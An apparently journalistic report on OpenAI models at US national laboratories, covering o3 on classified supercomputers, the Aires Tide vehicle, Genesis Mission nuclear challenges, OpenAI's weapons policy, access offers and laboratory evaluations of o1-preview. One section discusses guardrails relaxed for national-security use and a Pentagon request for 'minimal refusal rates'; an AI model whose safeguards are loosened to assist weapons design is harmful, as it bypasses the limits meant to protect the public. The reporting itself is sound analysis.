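In a more ambitious arrangement, the model operates the simulation software. Daniel Turner of Sandia explained the process in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. He led the laboratory's part of Aires Tide, a project to build a test vehicle for the nuclear weapons programme. If an engineer wants to hold the payload in a certain place without letting it heat up in flight, the AI starts a set of simulations, compares the results and presents several options, and the engineer chooses one. Livermore's supercomputer El Capitan did all the calculations of heat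 flow and vibration. SIGNAL Media listed "OpenAI Version 3" among the tools, which almost certainly means o3.

Lawrence Livermore has drawn up a similar arrangement. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026), a set of slides for an outside review of the laboratory's computing, describes connecting o3 to the programs that schedule jobs on its supercomputers, to its file storage and to tools for 3D printing. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to call other software. The slides do not show how many people use the connection. According to the slides, the laboratory also offers staff open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as alternatives to o3.

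Outside weapons work, *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division of labour, in which reasoning models set up and analysed physics simulations.

Models take over some of the work that used to train junior scientists. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist at Los Alamos's National Security AI Office, told Vox that the laboratory must be "intentional about how we train the next generation". The concern is more pressing in weapons work because a designer who was 30 when the US last tested a nuclear weapon turned 64 in 2026.

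### Aires Tide

The clearest confirmed use of OpenAI's model in the weapons programme is in the design of Aires Tide, an 11-foot cone-shaped vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would meet on the way to its target. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, the team used AI tools to design the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including the positions of sensors and power connections, and to help it withstand heat and stress.

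In its June announcement, NNSA (2026) called the result "15 times cheaper and seven times faster" than traditional manufacturing. Sandia's dates suggest it was about five times faster, since the laboratories took five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, for a process that normally takes about two years. Neither organisation published the costs behind the "15 times cheaper" figure.

AI also accounts for only part of the saving. The team printed the metal body as seven nested pieces at the same time, in less than six days, and SIGNAL Media credited this step with significantly cutting time and cost. To isolate o3's contribution, the laboratories would need a second vehicle that was designed by hand and printed the same way, but they have not described one.

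In May 2026 the team flight-tested two smaller versions of the vehicle by dropping them from a balloon about 32,000 feet above the Utah desert, and recovered one. Even without air resistance, an object falling from that height would reach only about 440 metres a second, while a long-range missile's warhead re-enters the atmosphere at roughly 7,000. The drops could test whether the vehicle fell stably and its instruments worked, but they could not reproduce the heat of re-entry. Sandia National Laboratories described Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator, "not for production".

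The project confirms that the weapons laboratories use o3 for engineering, but it does not show that o3 has helped with a nuclear explosive. The design problems the engineers described would be much the same for a civilian research rocket.

### Plutonium, biology and explosives

When Los Alamos National Laboratory launched o3 on its Venado supercomputer in August 2025, it gave two examples of the computer's planned work: the ageing of plutonium and "effective guardrails against biological threats". Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reported that the computer was already assisting research on plutonium. But Venado also runs physics simulations, so the report does not establish that o3 is involved in that research.

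Teresa Robbins, then acting head of NNSA, said that NNSA was already using its computers and AI to analyse diagnostic data, improve the design of experiments and run its facilities better. Robbins described the partnership with OpenAI in the future tense, saying only that it "will assist" the three laboratories.

Plutonium ages because it is radioactive. Each atom that decays knocks its neighbours out of place and leaves helium in the metal, and over decades this damage could change how a pit behaves when the explosive crushes it. Most pits in the US stockpile date from before 1990. Los Alamos has started making new ones, at great expense, and the number it needs depends partly on how long the old ones last. A language model could help scientists find earlier results or set up simulations, but the evidence about ageing has to come from samples of the metal.

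The biological example is unrelated to warheads. Los Alamos National Laboratory had already worked with OpenAI for a year on how bioscience researchers can use chatbots safely. The phrase about guardrails presumably refers to similar work. The laboratory did not explain why such research belongs on a classified machine. One likely reason is that a study of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous information.

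Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, described the other two uses to Vox, largely as questions. The first was whether the laboratory could make a high explosive that does not react when someone drops it, or one without toxic ingredients that endanger the people handling it. The second was whether it could find weapon components that are cheaper, easier and safer to manufacture.

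The first aim predates AI, and some US warheads already contain "insensitive" explosives, which are much less likely to go off in a fall or a fire. A language model might shorten the search for a better one, but a different explosive would compress the pit differently, and the laboratories would have to show without a nuclear test that the warhead still works. Cheaper components are a more realistic goal for parts such as brackets and casings. Aires Tide is the nearest evidence for that, although it is not a weapon component.

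### The seven nuclear challenges of the Genesis Mission

DOE published 26 challenges for the Genesis Mission in February 2026. By Scientific American's count, seven of them focus on nuclear weapons and national security. In each, DOE wants to use AI to do the following:

- combine sensor readings, simulations and intelligence reports, so that emergency teams can respond to a nuclear threat in hours instead of days
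- convert eight decades of nuclear records into data that scientists can search and use in simulations
- schedule experiments at nuclear research facilities, steer them as they run and analyse the results
- link the laboratories that design weapons with the plants that produce them, to shorten the exchanges between the two
- search satellite images and other data for signs that someone is diverting nuclear material or building a weapon
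- draft safety analyses and work plans for hazardous facilities, cutting planning and paperwork time by more than half
- trace nuclear material, or the debris of an explosion, to its source

Three of the seven challenges are about detecting, tracing or responding to nuclear threats from others. The other four mainly serve the US arsenal. Only the challenge on safety paperwork mentions large language models by name, and none mentions OpenAI. For several of the other challenges, DOE wants AI that works with images, sensor data or physics, which may have little in common with o3.

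The count of seven also excludes a challenge on materials for "Strategic Deterrence", in which the U.S. Department of Energy proposed AI agents that would invent and test ways to purify plutonium. The agents would pass only the best methods to scientists, cutting development from months to days.

The list grew to 33 challenges in July 2026, when other federal agencies joined, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*. The new version, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, is more direct about weapons. DOE and the Pentagon plan to use AI to design "conventional and nuclear weapon components and full systems" and to cut development from years to months. Applying the Aires Tide method to weapons themselves, the AI would turn a weapon's requirements into simulations, build the meshes, plan informative tests and sort the results for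 experts, who would monitor and steer the process.

DOE also combined much of its earlier work on experiments, old data and production into one challenge. It promised to keep "weapon professionals responsible for high-consequence technical judgment", but that promise doesn't specify how closely a professional must check a design supported by thousands of simulations.

### "Nuclear weapon safety"

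Engadget's headline in January 2025 described the agreement as being for research and "nuclear weapon safety", and The Decoder wrote about the laboratories' "nuclear safety program". To a weapons engineer, safety means that a warhead does not go off by accident. Lang's less reactive explosive fits that meaning. Plutonium ageing mainly concerns reliability, which is whether a warhead works when used.

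OpenAI had written about reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. That is a fairly good description of the three Genesis challenges about outside threats but a poor one of faster weapons production. In a fact sheet on Genesis, the U.S. Department of Energy promised to ensure the "safety and reliability" of the stockpile, which covers maintenance but not new designs.

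NNSA's administrator, Williams (2026), wrote in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the laboratories will use the Genesis platform to improve warhead designs, discover strategic materials and speed up production. Williams also wants "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those the government already plans to build. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, listed "deploying more and better nuclear weapons" as one of the programme's aims.

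Williams argued that this work would make the world more stable, because rivals would gain little by developing new kinds of nuclear weapon if the United States could quickly build a weapon to answer any new threat. Williams called this a "capabilities race" rather than an arms race.

A rival could draw the opposite conclusion and speed up its own programme before the United States gets ahead. DOE reasoned this way in the July list, where it justified faster weapons design by citing adversaries' "clear intent to accelerate their own weapon development". Work on new warheads therefore reduces the risk of nuclear war only if Williams is right about how rivals will respond. OpenAI did not make that argument in 2025, and a reader of its description would not expect the programme that NNSA now describes.

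### OpenAI's weapons policy and its promised review

OpenAI's general rules appear to forbid this kind of work. In January 2025 its usage policies prohibited customers from using its services to "develop or use weapons", a ban the company had kept when it removed a separate one on "military and warfare" uses a year earlier. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) that took effect that October is broader and more explicit. It bars "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons and CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive) weapons. Engineers had begun designing Aires Tide that October.

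The contract with the laboratories may override the policy, as negotiated agreements often override standard terms. OpenAI might also argue that the policy covers only its "services", while Venado is a government computer running a copy of the model. The company did not mention the policy when it announced the agreement, so its reasoning is unknown.

OpenAI published three "red lines" for its later agreement with the Pentagon, ruling out the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. None of these would stop a laboratory from using a model to design a warhead, and OpenAI has not said that they apply to DOE. It criticised competitors for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work, which suggests that it does not consider a usage policy enough by itself.

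That makes the "careful and selective review of use cases" that OpenAI promised for nuclear work more important. It is still not publicly known who does the reviewing. Aires Tide was an obvious candidate for review, but neither NNSA nor Sandia described one, and Williams did not mention any role for OpenAI in approving projects. DOE's challenges call for approval steps and audit logs, but the government would run these controls on itself.

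OpenAI's cleared researchers could judge a description of the work before a project starts, but they would have more trouble checking what happens afterwards. According to Williams, only the US government can see the model's outputs on the classified computers.

### Whether the installed model refuses nuclear questions

OpenAI can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or it can add separate filters that block certain questions and answers. An operator can leave the filters out of a closed installation. Trained refusals are built into the model's weights, although OpenAI can supply a differently trained version or instructions that relax them.

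The best public evidence about the laboratories' copy comes from Williams, who wrote that the commercial model behind Aires Tide runs with guardrails "specially configured for national security use cases". The laboratories therefore do not use the ordinary ChatGPT settings, but the model still has some limits, which Williams did not explain. The model probably answers more questions about nuclear weapons than the public version does, given who uses it. But no one has published a question that it answered or refused, and Aires Tide does not settle the matter, since designing a heat-resistant cone need not involve nuclear secrets.

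The Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" concerned a different customer and contract, so it does not settle the question either. Whether the signed contract included that clause is also disputed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed it did, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

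### Launch decisions and the danger of an oracle

No public source describes a role for OpenAI's models in deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Williams said that AI can help design and build warheads, but that the decision to use them belongs to the president alone. Webster rejected comparisons with Skynet, the machine that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, telling Vox that "that's not what's going on here at all."

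Lin agrees that nobody in the military or the government is proposing to hand over launch decisions. In Scientific American, Lin placed the possible uses on a "stupid-benign spectrum" that runs from letting AI launch weapons to correcting the grammar of a nuclear policy memo. The plans for Genesis fall in between. Scientific American placed the challenge that links weapons design with production closer to the alarming end, because it would speed up work on new weapons.

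Lin's warning concerns a different use of AI, judging whether an attack has happened or is about to. Lin told Scientific American that many people wrongly treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth". A later test can reveal a mistake in a simulated component, but a mistaken warning of an attack may reach a president who has only minutes to act.

Two of the Genesis challenges come close to this case. In the first, DOE wants AI to assess nuclear threats for officials during a crisis, "embedding AI into critical decision loops". In the second, it wants AI to help quickly identify who supplied the material for a nuclear attack, so that adversaries expect "decisive American retribution". The president would still decide in both cases, but could base that decision on an AI system's conclusion about who was responsible. DOE has asked for human approval, measures of uncertainty and adversarial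 testing in the crisis system, and for expert oversight of the forensic one. These precautions address Lin's concern only if the people in charge have the time and confidence to reject the system's answer.

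## Access for unclassified research

Only people with a clearance can use the copy of o3 on Venado, and only at the three weapons laboratories. A chemist at Argonne or a particle physicist at Fermilab has to reach OpenAI's models another way, usually over the internet, through a gateway the laboratory runs or an account it buys. Some of these routes predate the January 2025 agreement. In 2026 OpenAI and its competitors added free and discounted access under DOE's Genesis Mission.

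### Laboratory gateways

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, gives its employees OpenAI's language models through an internal interface called Argo. According to the laboratory's *How generative artificial intelligence is changing work at a national laboratory*, staff regularly handle unpublished results, proprietary information and controlled unclassified documents, which federal rules forbid them to share freely. The laboratory considers Argo more secure than ChatGPT because Argo does not store or share what users type.

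That protection does not determine which documents a scientist may enter into Argo. OpenAI keeps the weights of its main models to itself, with Venado as a rare exception. Argo therefore almost certainly sends each question, along with any controlled document entered with it, to a commercial data centre outside the laboratory.

Argo opened in December 2023, according to a seminar notice from Argonne National Laboratory (2025), although the laboratory's article gives 2024. It has since added a programming interface, so a scientist can write a program that sends questions to the model automatically, for instance to sort a thousand abstracts by topic, instead of pasting them into a chat window. Argonne presumably pays for Argo from its operating budget, which comes mostly from DOE, but it has not published the cost.

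Argonne later added a commercial gateway, Ask Sage, which offers more than 25 language models and charges by usage. Ask Sage advertises that it meets the federal standards for controlled unclassified information and holds a "FedRAMP High" authorisation, the government's strictest security rating for cloud services that handle unclassified data. This is the clearest publicly described route for controlled documents, though the description comes from the vendor.

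Scientists can also use an OpenAI model without sending any data to a company. Argonne's computing centre runs open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, on its own machines, and researchers at other laboratories, including Brookhaven and Fermilab, already use the service, MeriTalk reported in May 2026. Like the copy of o3 on Venado, these models do not change without notice, which Argonne considers an advantage over commercial services. However, GPT-OSS is less capable than the models OpenAI sells.

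### Accounts bought from OpenAI

A laboratory can also buy accounts directly. In 2025 OpenAI brought its work with the National Laboratories into a new division, OpenAI for Government, which sells ChatGPT Enterprise and a version for public agencies called ChatGPT Gov. OpenAI does not train its models on Enterprise customers' prompts or the answers they receive. The text still passes through machines outside the laboratory, so each laboratory has to decide what its staff may enter.

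OpenAI cut its licence fee for governments from $15 per user per month to nothing and halved its usage charges under an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency. The terms, set out in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), run for 27 months from 1 October 2026. An agency saves $405 per user in licence fees over that time.

It is unclear how many of the laboratories qualify. OpenAI made the offer to federal, state, local and tribal governments, and only the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government runs itself, clearly fits. But OpenAI included Lawrence Livermore in its examples of what public servants had achieved, crediting ChatGPT with cutting months of work on a preliminary fusion model to hours. This suggests the company considers Livermore, which a contractor runs, a government customer. Federal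 purchasing rules have also long let agencies authorise certain contractors to buy on government terms, so DOE could probably extend the discount to contractor-run laboratories.

University scientists who collaborate with the laboratories can also use OpenAI's programme of free access to its frontier models. OpenAI expanded the programme to 200,000 academic researchers worldwide in November 2026, according to its news page, *Science*. Whether laboratory employees count as academics depends on the programme's rules.

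### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put DOE in charge. Its goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, leads the mission. In the announcement that Los Alamos National Laboratory reposted, Gil described linking the government's supercomputers, data and experimental facilities into "one closed-loop system". In this loop, an AI system proposes an experiment, automated instruments run it, and the results shape the next proposal.

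The Department of Energy calls the shared infrastructure the American Science and Security Platform. It began funding the platform in December 2025 with awards for a science cloud and a consortium to build scientific AI models, according to the department's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*.

The executive order set deadlines of 60 to 270 days but no budget, as Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission* pointed out. The 270 days ran out on 21 August 2026. The money came in a series of announcements:

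- **December 2025:** DOE announced $320 million for AI projects, largely at the National Laboratories, as Zhang (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics.
- **March 2026:** DOE invited research teams to compete for $293 million.
- **June 2026:** DOE and Japan agreed on a $1 billion partnership, according to GovConWire.
- **July 2026:** The administration announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 federal agencies, in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). On the same day the Department of Energy (2026) counted more than $800 million in support from outside partners.
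- **October 2026:** Eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, as reported by Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*.

These figures can't be reliably added together. The July total may well include the research competition from March, and the October pledges may include offers that companies had already made in July. The partners' contributions also consist partly of credits and expertise, and the companies set the value of these themselves.

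Some of the federal money is not new either. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputing, found that the $320 million included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme that dates from 2001, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment that has run since the 1980s. He concluded that DOE was relabelling existing money. In a related dispute a year later, Gil rejected reports that the office was diverting research funds to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Diverting funds would take money from other scientists' grants, whereas relabelling changes only a grant's name.

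In July DOE chose 278 projects from the competition. The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to a team led by Idaho National Laboratory that wants to halve the time and operating cost of nuclear reactors (Nuclear News, *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*, 2026). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects between them, on topics including fusion and critical minerals (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, 2026). Further awards in October brought the total to 297 (Department of Energy, *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science*, 2026).

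DOE required every large team to have a private-sector partner. Wilkinson reported that more companies took part in the 278 projects than universities, laboratories or nonprofits. An AI company that gives researchers free use of its models therefore also improves its chances of joining federally funded projects.

### The memorandum of December 2025

OpenAI joined Genesis on 18 December 2025 by signing a memorandum of understanding with DOE. Such a memorandum is a statement of intent that usually obliges neither party to pay or deliver anything. This one covers only the exchange of information and expertise and leaves projects to later agreements. OpenAI gave fusion energy as an example of a subject they might explore.

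The memorandum did not by itself give any scientist an account. To provide accounts, OpenAI would have to agree with DOE or a laboratory on who may use which model, with what data and at whose expense. OpenAI has not published any such agreement.

The memorandum did not give OpenAI a special position. DOE announced agreements with 24 organisations that month, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*), and was still inviting proposals from others.

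### What OpenAI promised in July 2026

OpenAI made its first specific offers under Genesis on 22 July 2026, the day DOE announced the 278 projects. OpenAI made six and stated a price for three of them.

OpenAI's widest-reaching offer was $4 million of Codex access for about 2,000 Genesis researchers, or $2,000 each. OpenAI set no time limit on the $2,000, which comes to about $167 a month if spread over a year. It did not explain how it would choose the researchers. If they all belong to the 278 projects, there would be about seven per project.

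Two thousand people are 13 per cent of the 15,000 scientists in OpenAI's 2025 announcement and 5 per cent of DOE's own count of 40,000. The 15,000 was a headcount, not the number offered access. The share of laboratory staff who get places is lower than these percentages, because some places go to universities.

OpenAI also committed $3 million worth of API use to two research campaigns. An API (application programming interface) lets a program send questions to a model, and OpenAI bills for the amount of text the model reads and writes.

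For other projects, OpenAI offered participating researchers up to $10 million of API use for $2.5 million, a discount of 75 per cent. Governments get a 50 per cent discount, though it may not cover the API. OpenAI's wording suggests that the $10 million is a limit for the whole programme. Shared equally among 2,000 researchers, it would give each of them $5,000 of use for $1,250.

If researchers take up the whole discount, the three priced offers are worth this much:

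$4 million + $3 million + ($10 million − $2.5 million) = $14.5 million

That is the value at OpenAI's list prices. The company's own cost of running the models is probably lower.

The other three offers have no published price and go to people whom OpenAI or the laboratories select. Researchers on "eligible" biology projects can use GPT-Rosalind, a system specialised for bioscience. Laboratory leaders whom OpenAI trusts get some models and features early, so they can prepare tests, software and computers before their staff start using the new models and features. Selected cybersecurity researchers get wider access to advanced cyber capabilities for defensive work. OpenAI did not publish its criteria for any of the three. Restrictions make sense for biology and cybersecurity, where a model that helps a defender find a weakness may also help an attacker.

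The cyber offer may already be out of date. In September OpenAI promised to approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue, its service for cyber defenders, at half price. A laboratory that counts as a government body would no longer need to be among the selected few to get it. Defenders can also apply for Daybreak Red, which covers riskier work such as checking whether a software flaw can be exploited, but they pay the full commercial rate.

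OpenAI set no rules about data in its July offers. Codex and the API normally run on machines outside the laboratories, so researchers cannot use them with classified information. Each laboratory's own policy governs the use of other data.

### The two research campaigns

One of the campaigns is a search for better superconductors. These materials carry electricity without resistance, so none is lost as heat, but the known ones need very low temperatures or enormous pressure, which makes them impractical for most power lines and motors. OpenAI wants to find materials that work at higher temperatures and practical pressures by combining its models with simulations, laboratory experiments and the knowledge of materials scientists.

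As with new materials for weapons, most of the work is making and measuring the candidates. OpenAI's $3 million is for both campaigns and covers only use of the models, so the laboratories or DOE would have to pay for the experiments.

OpenAI calls the other campaign "An Atlas of the Machine-Accessible Frontier". It would survey scientific problems and separate those that AI can already advance with existing knowledge, data and computing from those that need new evidence from the physical world. A recent result is of the first kind, because it took no new measurements. In November 2026 OpenAI described how its model GPT-6 Astra helped to turn an idea for defining the Standard Model on a grid of points into a detailed proof. The Standard Model is physicists' theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity. Developing a new superconductor is a problem of the second kind, because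 the material has to exist before anyone can test it.

Such an atlas could help DOE decide where to spend money on models and where on instruments. It would also be a survey, partly funded by OpenAI, of what OpenAI's own product can do. The atlas's value will depend on whether independent scientists choose the problems and judge the answers. OpenAI wrote that researchers must define the questions and validate the results, but it did not explain how the campaign would ensure this.

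Neither campaign has shown public progress since July, when OpenAI said only that it "intended" to include them. It does not appear to have since announced a team, a participating laboratory or a starting date. In mid-November its science news page listed four items, none about the campaigns, but all four were from the same two days, so the omission proves little. Finding a new material within four months would also be very quick, although naming a research team in that time would not be.

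### What other companies offer

OpenAI is one of many suppliers, and in July 2026 it was a small one. The table lists the offers with a published value. OpenAI's July figure is the sum calculated above.

| Company | Date | Value | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | October 2026 | $1 billion over five years | AI tools and computing credits |
| AMD | October 2026 | $500 million | AI tools and computing credits |
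| OpenAI | October 2026 | $200 million | AI tools and computing credits |
| Microsoft | July 2026 | $60 million | AI for science, with an office to coordinate projects |
| Amazon Web Services | February 2026 | up to $50 million over three years | cloud credits |
| Google | July 2026 | $40 million | use of AI models and cloud credits |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | up to $14.5 million | Codex and API use |

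The October figures come from Wilkinson, and Nvidia's five-year period comes from Constantin (2026), *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*. The Microsoft and Amazon amounts come from Microsoft's *Powering America's Genesis Mission* and GeekWire.

OpenAI's October pledge of $200 million is almost 14 times the value of its July offers. Wilkinson did not report how long the money has to last, how much of it is for the National Laboratories or whether it includes what OpenAI had promised in July. If spread over five years, like Nvidia's, it would come to $40 million a year. The pledge was the third largest of the 11, ahead of Google's and Anthropic's October contributions, although Wilkinson gave no amounts for those two.

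Google's July offer was much broader than OpenAI's. It promised one year of Gemini, Google's rival to ChatGPT, to "tens of thousands of users" at the laboratories, including administrators as well as scientists (Kohli and Narain, 2026, *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery*). That is at least ten times OpenAI's 2,000. When the year ends, the laboratories will have to pay, negotiate an extension or give up the accounts.

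Google is also giving Genesis award winners specialised tools, such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, and AlphaEvolve, which designs algorithms. Kohli and Narain wrote that researchers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies cut microscope calibration from over 90 minutes to about 13 by connecting Gemini to their microscopes. OpenAI's July offers include only one specialised scientific system, GPT-Rosalind, which is restricted to selected biologists.

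Anthropic has its strongest position at Lawrence Livermore. The laboratory expanded its use of Claude in July 2025, after a pilot and a day in March when about 3,200 staff tried the model, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* (2025). Livermore's scientists can use Claude and ChatGPT for unclassified work, and those with clearances can use o3 for classified work. In its post on Genesis, Anthropic described wider use across American research institutions only as a future possibility.

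DOE is also trying to reduce its dependence on all of these companies. It has started a programme with industry partners to build open-weight models for science, which laboratories could adapt to their own data. The first partner is Arcee AI, a much smaller company than OpenAI or Google. DOE set a deadline of 14 August 2026 for the first round of applications from others who want to contribute.

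## What laboratory scientists found when they tested the models

On 1 November 2024, Argonne National Laboratory invited its researchers to bring a scientific problem and work on it with o1-preview, the early version of o1. The researchers used the model through the laboratory's Argo gateway, and Argonne recorded 180 conversations. Afterwards they rated the experience on five scales from 1 to 5. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of researchers who chose high scores on each scale.

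| What the researchers rated | High scores | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Importance to their team's success | "very important" or "critical" | 82% |
| Effect on productivity | significant or noticeable improvement | 59% |
| Level as a colleague | PhD student or postdoc | 51% |
| Quality of the solution | exceptional or strong | 50% |
| Novelty of the solution | notably novel or groundbreaking | 21% |

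The researchers valued o1-preview more as an assistant than as a source of ideas. Two in five did not report a noticeable gain in productivity, yet four in five considered such models very important or critical to their team. Expectations of better models may explain some of the gap. Argonne's questions resemble those of a smaller Los Alamos study, whose question about the model's importance covered "the improvements expected over the next few years". A scientist disappointed by the 2024 model could still give a high score on that question.

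### What the ratings leave out

All the participants were volunteers, and people who expect little from AI are less likely to volunteer. They also chose their own problems. No second group worked on the same problems without the model, so the 59 per cent is a count of impressions rather than a measured saving of time. The participants gave their scores at the end of the session, before they could have tested most of the answers in an experiment. Cappello and colleagues cautioned that the results are not a definitive assessment, and that five broad questions can't show which scientific skills a model lacks.

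The Los Alamos study has the same weaknesses, but it is more useful because it describes each project in detail. Some of the laboratory's staff were at a research meeting at the University of Michigan on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. The next day, Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues asked almost twenty researchers to choose a meaningful technical problem and try to solve it with the model by the following Wednesday. *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security* (2024) covers the 16 problems they worked on. The group rated 80 per cent of the solutions acceptable or better and 40 per cent strong or better, and many participants thought the model had at least doubled their speed.

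One researcher used a model to do the algebra for a quantum algorithm in about an hour, including checking the result, instead of about a day. Another finished a project on the geometry of colour in two days and estimated that it would have taken two weeks without the model, even though the model made a sign error and needed a lot of guidance. In a third project, o1-preview solved a probability problem on the first attempt, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not finish it even with hints.

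Other projects went badly. A control theorist gave o1-preview a problem from their own specialty, based on unpublished thesis results that the GPT models had not seen. It knew the standard techniques but overlooked that the system's uncertainties change over time, and it kept returning to wrong solutions after the researcher objected. In a project on forecasting turbulence, it kept using a simulation method that repeatedly produced numerical errors, and the researcher found o1-preview slower and wordier than the previous model. A combustion researcher reported almost no gain in productivity because the answers were often incomplete or too broad.

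Pruet and colleagues wanted a quick sense of a new technology, and wrote that the exercise was not "rigorous or statistically defensible". The study is good evidence of what the model could sometimes do, but not of how often it could do it. The gains depended strongly on whether the researcher could check an answer quickly, which seems likely to hold more widely.

### The evaluation method Argonne proposed

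Argonne wanted a fuller way to judge a model as a research assistant. Its method, EAIRA, combines four kinds of test:

- **Multiple-choice questions** test how much a model knows. Argonne had 140 experts write and review questions at organised events, with a language model adding more. Of the 317 questions that had gone through review, experts accepted 254.
- **Open-response questions** ask for an explanation or a working program, which an expert or a computer can check against a known solution.
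- **Lab-style experiments** take a model through a whole research problem. An expert questions it for between four and twelve hours, with a second person supervising, and they grade each stage of the work.
- **Field-style experiments** use software to analyse thousands of ordinary conversations, for instance by recording the traffic through a gateway such as Argo. If a scientist keeps rephrasing a question or gives up, that suggests that the model failed.

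One of the lab-style experiments concerned checkpointing, the practice of saving a copy of an AI model during training so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Saving normally interrupts the training. A prize-winning 2024 paper showed how to avoid most of the delay by copying the model's weights while they stay fixed, which they do for most of each training step. Argonne's researchers tested whether language models could find the same idea. GPT-4o found it after five prompts, and o1-preview after one. Argo also gave o1-preview extra instructions about scientific work, which may account for part of the improvement.

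This is better evidence than a rating because the experts knew what a correct answer looked like. But two researchers spent five or six hours comparing models on a single task, and a result about checkpointing is weak evidence of how well the models do chemistry.

The November session was Argonne's first field-style experiment. The team selected 125 of the conversations and had Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 grade them on 29 scientific skills. Llama rated o1-preview highly for its knowledge, clear explanations and hypotheses, but found weaknesses in evaluating evidence critically, designing experiments and reasoning about causes. Cappello and colleagues called the grading a proof of concept that people still need to check, because language models tend to judge such work more generously than human reviewers do.

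They also concluded that detailed notes on each prompt and answer would be much more informative than a few overall scores. Busy scientists would not write such notes in their daily work, but they might at a specially organised event. The laboratories held one on the last day the *EAIRA* paper covers.

### The AI Jam of February 2025

On 28 February 2025, nine National Laboratories hosted the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session": Argonne, Berkeley, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Sandia sent nearly 50 people to Los Alamos, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025).

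OpenAI counted about 1,500 scientists. *It's Time to Jam*, Brookhaven's account of the day by Plata and Yazak, puts the number above 1,600. The scientists used OpenAI's o3-mini and o1 pro, and several laboratories also had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The full o3, which Los Alamos later installed on Venado, was not yet available.

Participants worked alone or in teams of up to three. They had to save their prompts, the model's outputs and their own observations, analysis and notes as readable text. If they used another AI tool to check an answer, they were supposed to include the full record of that exchange. Argonne National Laboratory's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* describes the aim as an "early estimate" of how such tools could benefit science, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory described the results as a first pass.

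The collection could be much more valuable than the 180 conversations from November. OpenAI's *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"* reports more than 4,000 research questions and 20,000 prompts. That is about five prompts per question and 13 per scientist, enough to show how people corrected a model and whether the corrections worked.

### Who may use the records

*1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), Argonne National Laboratory's registration page for the event, gives the rules for the data. Each participant first reviewed their own records and could remove anything sensitive. The laboratories then combined the records, and laboratory leaders checked the collection, partly for facts that are harmless separately but sensitive together. After that check, the AI companies received the data. Each company reviewed the sessions that had used its own models and could flag items for removal.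 The remaining data became the "final approved corpus".

OpenAI and Anthropic may use this corpus for research and for developing, training and evaluating models. A DOE scientist's problem from the event, along with the scientist's notes on where the model went wrong, can therefore help train a commercial product. This material is valuable to AI companies because few people can write such problems and fewer can correct the answers. The rules do not mention payment for it. The laboratories may use the corpus in the same ways and share it with companies that join later events, but nobody may pass it to outsiders.

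The public has much more restricted access. The participating laboratories and companies must review any publication based on the corpus, but the rules left the length of that review undecided. External publications cannot link results to a particular model unless every participating AI company agrees, case by case, so OpenAI or Anthropic can block a public comparison of their models, even one that only reports how often each was wrong. The rules also set no limit on what a company may flag for removal. There is no evidence that either company has removed an unflattering conversation, but outsiders cannot check.

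### The missing report

OpenAI's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), published on the day of the event, promised a follow-up report on the findings. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025) repeated the promise in March. No report with measured results appears to have followed.

OpenAI published a short summary with the totals above and a list of topics scientists asked about, such as nuclear forensics, finding bacteria for medicines and improving weather calculations. The summary didn't include the share of correct answers, any ratings, or any comparison between models or subjects.

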